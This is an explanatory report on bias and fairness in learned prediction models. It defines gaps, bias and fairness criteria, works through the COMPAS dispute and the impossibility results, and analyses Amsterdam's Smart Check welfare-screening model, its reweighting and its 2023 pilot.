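# Bias and fairness in learned models, and how unequal predictions are traced to input features

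## What bias, disparity and fairness mean in a learned model

A learned model is a computer program that derives its rule for making predictions from past examples instead of following a rule that somebody wrote. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, employers use them to sort résumés, and courts use them to estimate who will commit another crime. Such a model can give markedly different results for women and men, or for people of different origin or race, even if nobody intended this and the model never receives these attributes as inputs. Research on bias and fairness tries to measure these differences, determine which are errors and which are unfair, and find the information about people that produces them.

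The field took its present shape from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts consult on bail and sentencing. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than comparable white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Both findings were correct, and an imperfect score cannot pass both tests when the groups reoffend at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* argues that the literature that grew from this dispute has "a hole at its very center" because scholars have not said what they take fairness to require, and so talk past one another.

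### How a model learns from features and labels

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan model from start to finish. A bank gathers records on, say, 1,000 people. Each record contains features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict. Here, the label is whether the person repaid an earlier loan. The team trains the model on 600 records, uses 100 to compare different versions, and holds back 300 for a final test.

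The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. If X is a person's features, Y the label and Ŷ ("Y-hat") the prediction, then Ŷ = f(X), where f is the formula. Training computes a prediction for every person in the training records and adds up how far the predictions are from the labels. This total is called the loss, and a common choice for it is the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all people i. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. The output is often a score between 0 and 1, and the bank picks a threshold above which the score counts as a yes (Ŷ = 1).

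This training procedure does not take group membership into account. Because the loss is a total over all examples, a formula that fits a large group closely and a small group badly can still have the lowest loss. Training also fits the predictions to the recorded label, regardless of how well that label matches the fact the bank cares about.

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or origin, where law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on it. The features in X may include A, but leaving it out does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features, called proxies, can carry the same information. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives area code and hairstyle as possible proxies for race.

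Writers on this subject use "class" both for a category that a model can predict and for a set of people. *Justice, Fairness, Bias*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, uses the second sense when it defines discrimination by the "groups or classes" to which people belong. Here, a class is always a predicted category, such as "repays" or "defaults", and people who share a value of A form a group.

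### Gap, bias and unfairness

A disparity, or gap, is a difference between groups in some measured quantity, whether or not the difference is justified. A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, and it can occur in the data, the labels or the predictions. Calling people's treatment unfair is a value judgment that it is not impartial or that no good reason supports it.

A model's predictions can show a disparity between groups without being biased. Suppose a clinic sees 100 women and 100 men, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have thinning bones. A model that decides whom to send for a scan picks out exactly those 40 people. It flags 30% of the women and 10% of the men, a disparity of 20 percentage points, but it has no bias when measured against the patients' true condition because it makes no mistakes.

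Now let the clinic switch to a model that flags twenty women and twenty men. The gap in the flag rate is zero. But this model misses ten of the thirty women who are ill and sends ten healthy men for a scan, which is a systematic error against the same standard as before. Anyone who looked only at flag rates would call the second model an improvement. (A bias can also fall on everyone alike: a scale that adds two kilos to every patient is biased, and it opens no gap of any kind.)

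Suppose a warehouse firm buys the output of the earlier model that makes no mistakes, and turns away the forty people it flags. The predictions are as accurate as they were in the clinic, but many people would still call the result unfair, because applicants lose work over an illness that they did not choose and that the firm could accommodate, and because three times as many women as men lose work. People who think employers should be allowed to weigh such risks will disagree. Greater accuracy could not settle the disagreement, because the model already makes no mistakes.

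The flag rate in these cases is the quantity behind the simplest fairness criterion. A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that stands in for one idea of fairness, and demographic parity is the condition that the model gives a stated outcome at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two sides. For the clinic's accurate model it is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists demographic parity, under the name statistical parity, among eleven criteria that researchers have proposed, and observes that most researchers reject it as a requirement. They reject it because a perfect predictor violates it when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who truly have the outcome, as they do at the clinic. Suresh and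 Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, think that predictions independent of group might make sense in hiring, where the law forbids employers to weigh gender or ethnicity, but would be a mistake in medicine, where both can help a doctor interpret a patient's symptoms. Even in hiring, demographic parity is a separate question from legality. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn software developers that the popular four-fifths test of selection rates is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

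### The senses of the word "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean "deviation from a standard". An estimate can deviate from the true population value, a judgment from a moral norm, or a decision from a legal one. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in a book discussed in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, similarly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness, and holds that the word expresses blame in only some of its uses. A coin that lands heads too often, for example, is biased but not blameworthy. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a blameless sense at all. This dispute matters less for auditing a model than a point on which Kelly agrees with Danks and London, that a claim of bias is incomplete until someone names the standard.

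The word "bias" has at least three meanings. In statistics, it is an error that does not average out, so that estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low. In law, it means prejudice, or judgment based on preconceived notions instead of facts, and this is usually the meaning in news reports about "biased AI". The machine learning meaning goes back to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Hellström and colleagues explain, infinitely many formulas fit any set of records perfectly, but most are useless because they only memorise the records. A learning method therefore has to prefer some formulas in advance, for instance by considering only straight-line relationships. This preference is called inductive bias. Too little of it lets the formula follow noise in the data, while too much makes it fit old and new cases equally poorly. A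 model without inductive bias would learn nothing, so "remove all bias" is not sensible advice in this sense.

Audits and standards also use these terms inconsistently. ISO/IEC 24027, an international technical document, defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment" of objects, people or groups. In the vocabulary above, that is a gap, since the definition mentions no standard of correctness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), which quotes the definition, criticizes even scientific papers for using "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. The same number can therefore be called a "bias metric" in an audit and a "fairness metric" in a research paper. For example, ProPublica called the COMPAS score biased because its false alarm rate differed between two groups, and researchers have since classed equality of that rate as a fairness criterion.

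This confusion affects arguments about bias. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) find that the slogan "algorithms cannot be biased" equivocates on the word "biased". *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) criticizes the habit of treating bias and fairness as opposites, as if an unbiased model were automatically fair. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) distinguishes error from unequal treatment and adds that reducing error sometimes requires unequal treatment, as when a hospital allocates resources by patients' risk factors. The clinic that scans three times as many women as men is an example.

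### Where bias enters

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds. As Abeba Birhane summarises them in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context of use. Suresh and Guttag divide bias more finely, following the steps of building a model. They name seven sources of harm, which they call biases mainly "because of precedence", conceding that the word is overloaded. Their measurement category covers both features and labels, but it is useful to separate the two because an error in a feature distorts one input among many, while an error in the label distorts what the model learns to predict.

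- History. The records are accurate, but they describe a world that people may have reasons not to reproduce. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that mirrored the facts would show almost nobody but men.
- Sampling. The training data contain too few examples of some people, and the formula fits those people loosely. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model that learned from it recognised a "bridegroom" significantly less well in pictures from Pakistan or India.
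- Measurement of features. An input records the same conduct differently for different groups. If inspectors watch one factory more closely than another, its workers accumulate more errors on paper for work of the same quality.
- Choice of label. The recorded outcome captures only part of what the user wants to predict, or captures it better for some people than for others. A college that looks for successful students and trains its model on grade averages ignores other kinds of success, which different groups may show to different degrees.
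- Aggregation. One formula serves groups for which the same input means different things. HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group best, even if the data represent all of them equally.
- The learning step. A decision about how to train the model enlarges differences in accuracy. Engineers who compress a model to save space leave it with room for the most frequent patterns, and its performance drops for people with rarer ones.
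- Use in a new setting. People apply the output to a question that the builders did not have in mind. Courts have used tools for estimating the risk of a future crime to help fix the length of a sentence.

History is the odd one out in this list. Against the standard "matches the world", a search page with 5% women has no bias whatever. It is biased only against some view of what such a page ought to show, and Suresh and Guttag leave that view to the people whom the results affect and to others with a stake in them. (Google did change its results for "CEO" to include a higher proportion of women.)

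The learning step can itself introduce bias, although it is the source people most often deny, usually with the slogan "bias in, bias out". *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, and it separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is to blame. Hellström and colleagues describe loan systems that approve an application only if the model's certainty exceeds a manually set threshold. Less data about a group normally means less certainty, so members of a small group can be refused even when the model's best guess is "approve". A different threshold would change the outcome with the same data.

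Evaluation, Suresh and Guttag's remaining source of bias, hides a model's poor performance on groups that are rare in the test data. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common test collections for face analysis. Commercial systems performed much worse on these women, but this barely lowered their overall test results.

Different sources of bias need different remedies. In a hypothetical example from Suresh and Guttag, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women as less suitable tries the same remedy and sees no change. His labels are ratings that human assessors gave to past candidates, and additional ratings from the same assessors have the same bias.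 The two models could have looked alike on a chart of gaps between women and men.

### Fairness between groups, between individuals and in procedure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "algorithmic fairness" to refer to debates about when the use of an algorithm is fair in the ordinary sense. Much of fairness in that sense is impartiality, expressed in the old maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. Fairness also requires that the rule be justified. The warehouse firm applied one rule to everybody, but the complaint was that there was no good reason for the rule.

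Group fairness compares groups by their rates of favourable outcomes, as in demographic parity, or by their error rates. Individual fairness compares one person with another. In a version that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, designers define how similar two people are with respect to the task, and similar people must then receive similar outcomes. The two ideas can conflict. The clinic's second model flagged women and men for scans at equal rates, but it did so by missing some women who were ill and flagging men who were well.

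Both ideas depend on first deciding which similarities matter. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one because the white applicant earns more. On one view, the applicants differ in a relevant way, so the bank had a reason to treat them differently. On another, lower income is part of what it is to be Black in that society, so adjusting for income removes the very difference in question. Fairness also does not always require treating people differently when they differ. Airports scan everyone's bags although travellers pose unequal risks, and most people consider this uniform rule fair.

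Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. Someone who cannot learn why a model rejected her, or cannot contest the result and be heard, can object even if the model rejects everyone else in the same way. Some writers also want a human to make the decision, arguing that a machine has no moral duties and doesn't understand what is at stake. But human decision-makers are not always impartial. Albright found in 2019 that when judges could override the bail recommendations attached to risk scores, they were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation if the defendant was Black.

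### Why a criterion can be evidence without being a definition

Counterexamples show that satisfying a criterion such as demographic parity is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Such criteria can be mistaken for definitions of fairness because they are exact and fairness is not. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* shows how this happens in practice. An auditor who concludes that a model is unfair because it violates a criterion treats the criterion as necessary for fairness. An engineer who builds the criterion into training as a constraint, and then calls the product fair, treats it as sufficient.

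Demographic parity is not sufficient for fairness. For example, a college whose applicants are 80% white and 20% Black might use a model to predict who will graduate. The model is highly accurate for white applicants but selects Black applicants at random. Demographic parity holds because both groups are admitted at the same rate, but a Black applicant's ability has no effect on whether she gets in.

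Hedden argues that satisfying statistical parity criteria is not necessary for fairness, using a coin game that Fleisher retells. The game randomly assigns forty people to two rooms and gives each person a coin labeled with its true probability of landing heads. In room A, twelve coins are labeled 0.75 and eight are labeled 0.125. In room B, ten are labeled 0.6 and ten are labeled 0.4. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. A program predicts heads whenever the label exceeds 0.5, and no other rule could do better. It predicts heads for twelve people in room A and ten in room B, a demographic parity gap of ten percentage points. Its false alarm rates also differ between the rooms, yet nobody in either room has a grievance.

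Viganò and colleagues object that this program reads each coin's chances directly, whereas a learned model bases its prediction about a person on the behaviour of others. Fleisher changes the game so that the labels come from the past behaviour of other coins from the same factory run, which seems to meet the objection. But the rooms are still very different from race or sex, and philosophers who think fairness depends on the history of real groups will not accept the game as a test of it.

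Hedden makes an exception for calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Fleisher rejects even calibration. In his example, a city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint, and Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Since missing a poisoned child is far worse than making an unneeded visit, the city gives every house the top score. That score then corresponds to a different probability of lead paint for Black and white homeowners, but no one has reason to complain.

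Fleisher concludes that a criterion supplies defeasible evidence about whether a model is fair, which further facts can weaken or outweigh. Fingerprints on a knife are evidence of this kind, since a murderer may have worn gloves and an innocent person may own the knife. On this account, an evaluator first asks which moral reasons apply and what is known about the causes at work, then works out what a fair model's output should look like, and only then compares the actual output with it. Deborah Hellman similarly treats unequal ratios of the two kinds of error as suggestive of unfairness, and Hedden allows that violations of the criteria he rejects may be prima facie evidence. The view also explains why forcing a model to satisfy a criterion can fail to make it fairer. The college could close a gap in admissions by drawing lots among its Black applicants, but this would change the evidence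 while leaving those applicants worse off.

Beigang argues that satisfying fairness criteria is enough to avoid unfair discrimination. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues instead that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that researchers should study the organisation and politics around it. His objection is strong against anyone who judges fairness by statistics alone, but weaker against Fleisher, who already holds that how much a statistic matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose a risk score produces more false alarms about Black prisoners than about white ones. The gap counts heavily against the system if a false alarm means longer imprisonment, but may be no ground for complaint if it means an offer of helpful services.

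## Amsterdam's welfare screening model under four tests of fairness

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a learned model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. An applicant flagged by mistake could face an investigation in which officials may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. Payments may stall in the meantime. By the city's figures, more than half of the investigations of new applications find nothing wrong. The department wanted to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and treat groups fairly. It also gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports access to its code and documents, which makes this one of the best-documented attempts to build a fair model.

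### How the city built Smart Check

The city had reason to be careful about bias. A national algorithm for detecting fraud in child care benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The designers of Smart Check left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

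The model reads 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. It is an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so a caseworker can see what raised a score. Applications that score above 0.56 go to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee there checks whether the flag makes sense, another investigates, and a third person decides on the benefit. Someone who is wrongly flagged faces scrutiny but does not automatically lose the benefit.

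Welfare recipients had a say in the design through the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body. Its objections led the city to use fewer features and drop age. The council still opposed the whole project, arguing in March 2022 that an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations and recorded whether each case had been worth investigating, a judgment that the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of its audit, describes two consequences. If caseworkers had been quicker to judge non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, the model would learn to do the same. The training records also covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate, so more than half were labeled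 "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged only about 7% of the population.

### Four measures and two verdicts

The city tested the model by sorting applications into the four categories of a confusion matrix. Flagged applications are true positives if they warranted investigation and false positives if they did not. Applications the model did not flag are false negatives if they warranted investigation and true negatives if they did not. Lighthouse Reports obtained these counts separately for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, and computed four measures for the original model.

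| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

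The model fails demographic parity, which compares flag rates, because it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, by more than 18 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates is almost as large. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their files, the model flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. The false discovery rate, however, is higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. An official who looked only at flagged files would therefore conclude that the model flagged Dutch applicants too often.

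The city judged the model by the percentage of each group's members that the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that no group should bear more of it than another. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered this more a measure of the model's efficiency than of its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also more practical than the false positive rate, which can't be calculated without knowing the truth about everyone, including applicants no one investigated. The share requires this knowledge only for the people the model flagged.

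But the false positive share depends both on how often the model flags people who are not worth investigating and on how many such people a group contains. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of the non-Dutch group and 43.88% of its members who were not worth investigating, so those members were 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% of the group. The remaining 59.7% were worth investigating, which is the group's base rate. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%, and so a base rate of 47.0%. With these base rates, equal false positive shares would still leave applicants who were not worth investigating with unequal chances of a flag. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, those chances would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

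These base rates of about 60% and 47% describe the records used in the test, as investigators judged them. They are far too high to describe welfare applicants in general, and the difference between them is only as reliable as the investigators' labels. A fairly small bias in those labels could also reverse the one measure that favoured non-Dutch applicants. If investigators were wrong about one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants whose flags they upheld, the false discovery rate for that group would rise from 33.3% to 40.0%, slightly above the Dutch rate. Nobody has shown that investigators made such mistakes, and when the city examined its caseworkers, it found them more likely to flag Dutch nationals wrongly.

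### An identity that ties the measures together

The four measures cannot vary independently. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the equation that connects them. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, and TPR its true positive rate, which is the share of cases worth flagging that the model flags. The paper writes TPR as 1 − FNR, where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those cases that the model misses. Let PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, be the share of flags that are correct, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate.

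Correctly flagged people make up p × TPR of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones at (1 − PPV) / PPV. So

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

To check this on Amsterdam's figures we need the true positive rates. The model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants, 17.68% wrongly, so correct flags covered 35.36% of the group. Dividing by the base rate gives a true positive rate of 59.2%. The same steps give 20.88 / 47.0 = 44.4% for Dutch applicants. Then:

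- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439
- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259

Both match the published false positive rates, as they must, because the identity holds for any confusion matrix. The identity is useful for comparing the groups factor by factor. The non-Dutch false positive rate is 1.70 times the Dutch one. The base rate term is 1.67 times as large, the precision term 0.76 times and the true positive rate 1.33 times. The last two nearly cancel, so arithmetically the difference in recorded base rates accounts for almost the whole ratio. That does not excuse the gap, because the recorded base rates may reflect whom investigators suspected, and because the city could have chosen another threshold or built a more accurate model.

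### The COMPAS dispute

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS was about the same choice between measures. The score, made by the company Northpointe, runs from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

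COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe defended the score by the criterion called predictive parity, which requires equal precision in every group. On ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, and 59% of the white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also replying to ProPublica, tested calibration, the condition that a score means the same in every group:

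P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.

They found that COMPAS met this condition. Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. If one group has more 9s and 10s among its higher-risk scores and the other has more 5s and 6s, precision above the cutoff will differ even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

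ProPublica's complaint corresponds to a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named equalized odds. A prediction satisfies it if, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction is independent of group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1.

For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which considers only people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who will repay. In Amsterdam, the good outcome is not being flagged, and the people who deserve it are those with nothing wrong in their files, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

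Each side has a serious moral argument. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observe that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have an incentive to read the same score differently depending on race. Calibration removes that incentive. On the other side, the people in one group who never go on to reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than their counterparts in the other. Chouldechova expressed what this costs them in a simple model of sentencing. If a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between the groups by

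(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other).

With ProPublica's rates and sentences ranging from no jail to one year, that comes to an average of 0.21 years, or about eleven weeks, of extra jail for Black defendants who would not have reoffended.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

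ProPublica's COMPAS data have two known defects. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. It therefore kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders don't change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction. They do raise precision, the measure Northpointe relied on. The second defect is harder to fix. Courts record arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, every rate in the dispute is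 off by an unknown amount.

### What the impossibility result proves

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Put those unequal base rates into Chouldechova's identity and the dispute turns into a theorem. If precision is the same in two groups and p is not, then FPR and TPR cannot both be the same. With unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, predictive parity and equalized odds cannot hold together. (For yes-or-no flags there is one loophole: a model that misses some cases but never flags anyone wrongly has perfect precision and a false positive rate of zero in every group.)

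Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a version for scores at about the same time. They require strict calibration, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group have the outcome. They also require that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

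The proof is short, and Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give it in a convenient form. Call the average score of people with the outcome m₁ and that of people without it m₀. By assumption, both are the same in groups a and b. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

p_a = p_a m₁ + (1 − p_a) m₀ and p_b = p_b m₁ + (1 − p_b) m₀.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀). Since the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome scores exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0. The same limit applies to scores from any source, including probabilities that a panel of judges writes down by hand.

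Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their flag rates differ unless TPR equals FPR, which would mean that the model flags people at the same rate whether or not the flag is correct. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends examining base rates before enforcing demographic parity. Matsui Smola and Smola trace such conflicts to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

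### What the result leaves open

The theorem rules out all the gaps being zero at once, but it allows several of them to shrink together. Lighthouse Reports draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. It says that reducing bias on the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias on the false discovery rate, demographic parity, or both, and describes this as mathematically guaranteed.

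Amsterdam's own figures provide a counterexample in which all five gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrow together. If a random quarter of the original model's flags against non-Dutch applicants were withdrawn, the share of them flagged would fall from 53.0% to 39.8%, against 34.6% for Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate would fall from 43.9% to 32.9%, against 25.9%, and their true positive rate from 59.2% to 44.4%, which is exactly the Dutch figure. The share of all non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would fall to 13.3%, against 13.7%. These four gaps would shrink, but the gap in false discovery rates would not change, because random withdrawal removes right and wrong flags in proportion and leaves the non-Dutch rate at 33.3%. That gap would narrow too if the model also became slightly more accurate about Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 12.7% of them instead of 13.7%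 while catching as many real cases.

This lottery would miss more of the non-Dutch applications that deserve a check, and few people would want a city to run its welfare office that way, but it resembles a respectable method. Hardt and colleagues leave a trained model unchanged and adjust its outputs, using a separate threshold for each group and, where necessary, some randomness, until the error rates match. The adjustment requires the protected attribute for each decision, which the designers of Smart Check had set out to avoid using.

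How much room there is in practice depends on how exact the equality must be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and may accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, depending on the use. Under such tolerances they found, by analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, many models that nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and precision even when base rates differ moderately. At Amsterdam's base rates, a model with false positive rates of 20% for non-Dutch and 15% for Dutch applicants, and true positive rates of 60% and 65%, would have precision of about 82% and 79%, so no gap would exceed five points. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-fairness on all counts requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can allow moderate differences.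 Accuracy is harder to achieve. Smart Check's first model had a false positive rate of 44% in one group and missed more than half of the cases in the other, and accepting larger gaps between groups would not reduce those errors.

The theorem also assumes fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead assumes that people decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the classifier will affect them. A designer can then equalise error rates and adjust the rewards for compliance until both groups comply equally often, which makes precision equal too. If compliance is systematically harder for one group, however, this works only when the consequences of classification differ between the groups. An authority would have to attach different consequences to the same classification for people of different origin, which would be a fairness problem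 of its own.

By contrast, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite list of such comparisons while the groups' data still differ in a way that some further comparison would detect, even when base rates are equal. They call this remaining difference "residual unfairness". In this report's terms it is a gap, and whether it matters morally is a separate question. The result still matters in practice, because a city that tests five group characteristics learns only about those five.

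### Reweighting the training data

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Human experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few authorities do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

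The team knew that results like these would end the project, so it used reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts in the loss. Among applicants who had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants who had not been worth investigating.

Suppose, for example, that the records hold 100 people from each of two groups, and that 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are labelled "investigation worthy". In the first group, each record with that label gets a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83, and each of the other 40 records gets 50/40, or 1.25. In the second group, the 40 labelled records get 1.25 and the other 60 get 0.83. After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so a feature can't reduce the training loss merely by revealing which group a person belongs to.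 The labels and inputs stay the same, and the finished model doesn't need nationality as an input.

This makes the label independent of nationality in the training data. It does not directly target equal false positive shares, which the city had promised, so the city had to test whether it achieved them. In testing, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false positives, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

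The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, a real trade-off in this model even though no theorem required it. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse after the change. The city had not looked at parenthood, and Lighthouse Reports found that gap in its own analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that correcting for migration background as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

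### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. This time the model was biased against the opposite groups. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

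The training data probably explains the surplus of flags. About half the files used to train the model had a problem, and a score of 0.56 suggests a 56% chance of a problem only in a population like that one. If the true rate among ordinary applicants is 7%, and applications with and without problems otherwise look as they did in training, the odds behind a score of 0.56 fall from about 1.27 to 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. A threshold that seemed strict during development would then have flagged many applications on weak suspicion. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

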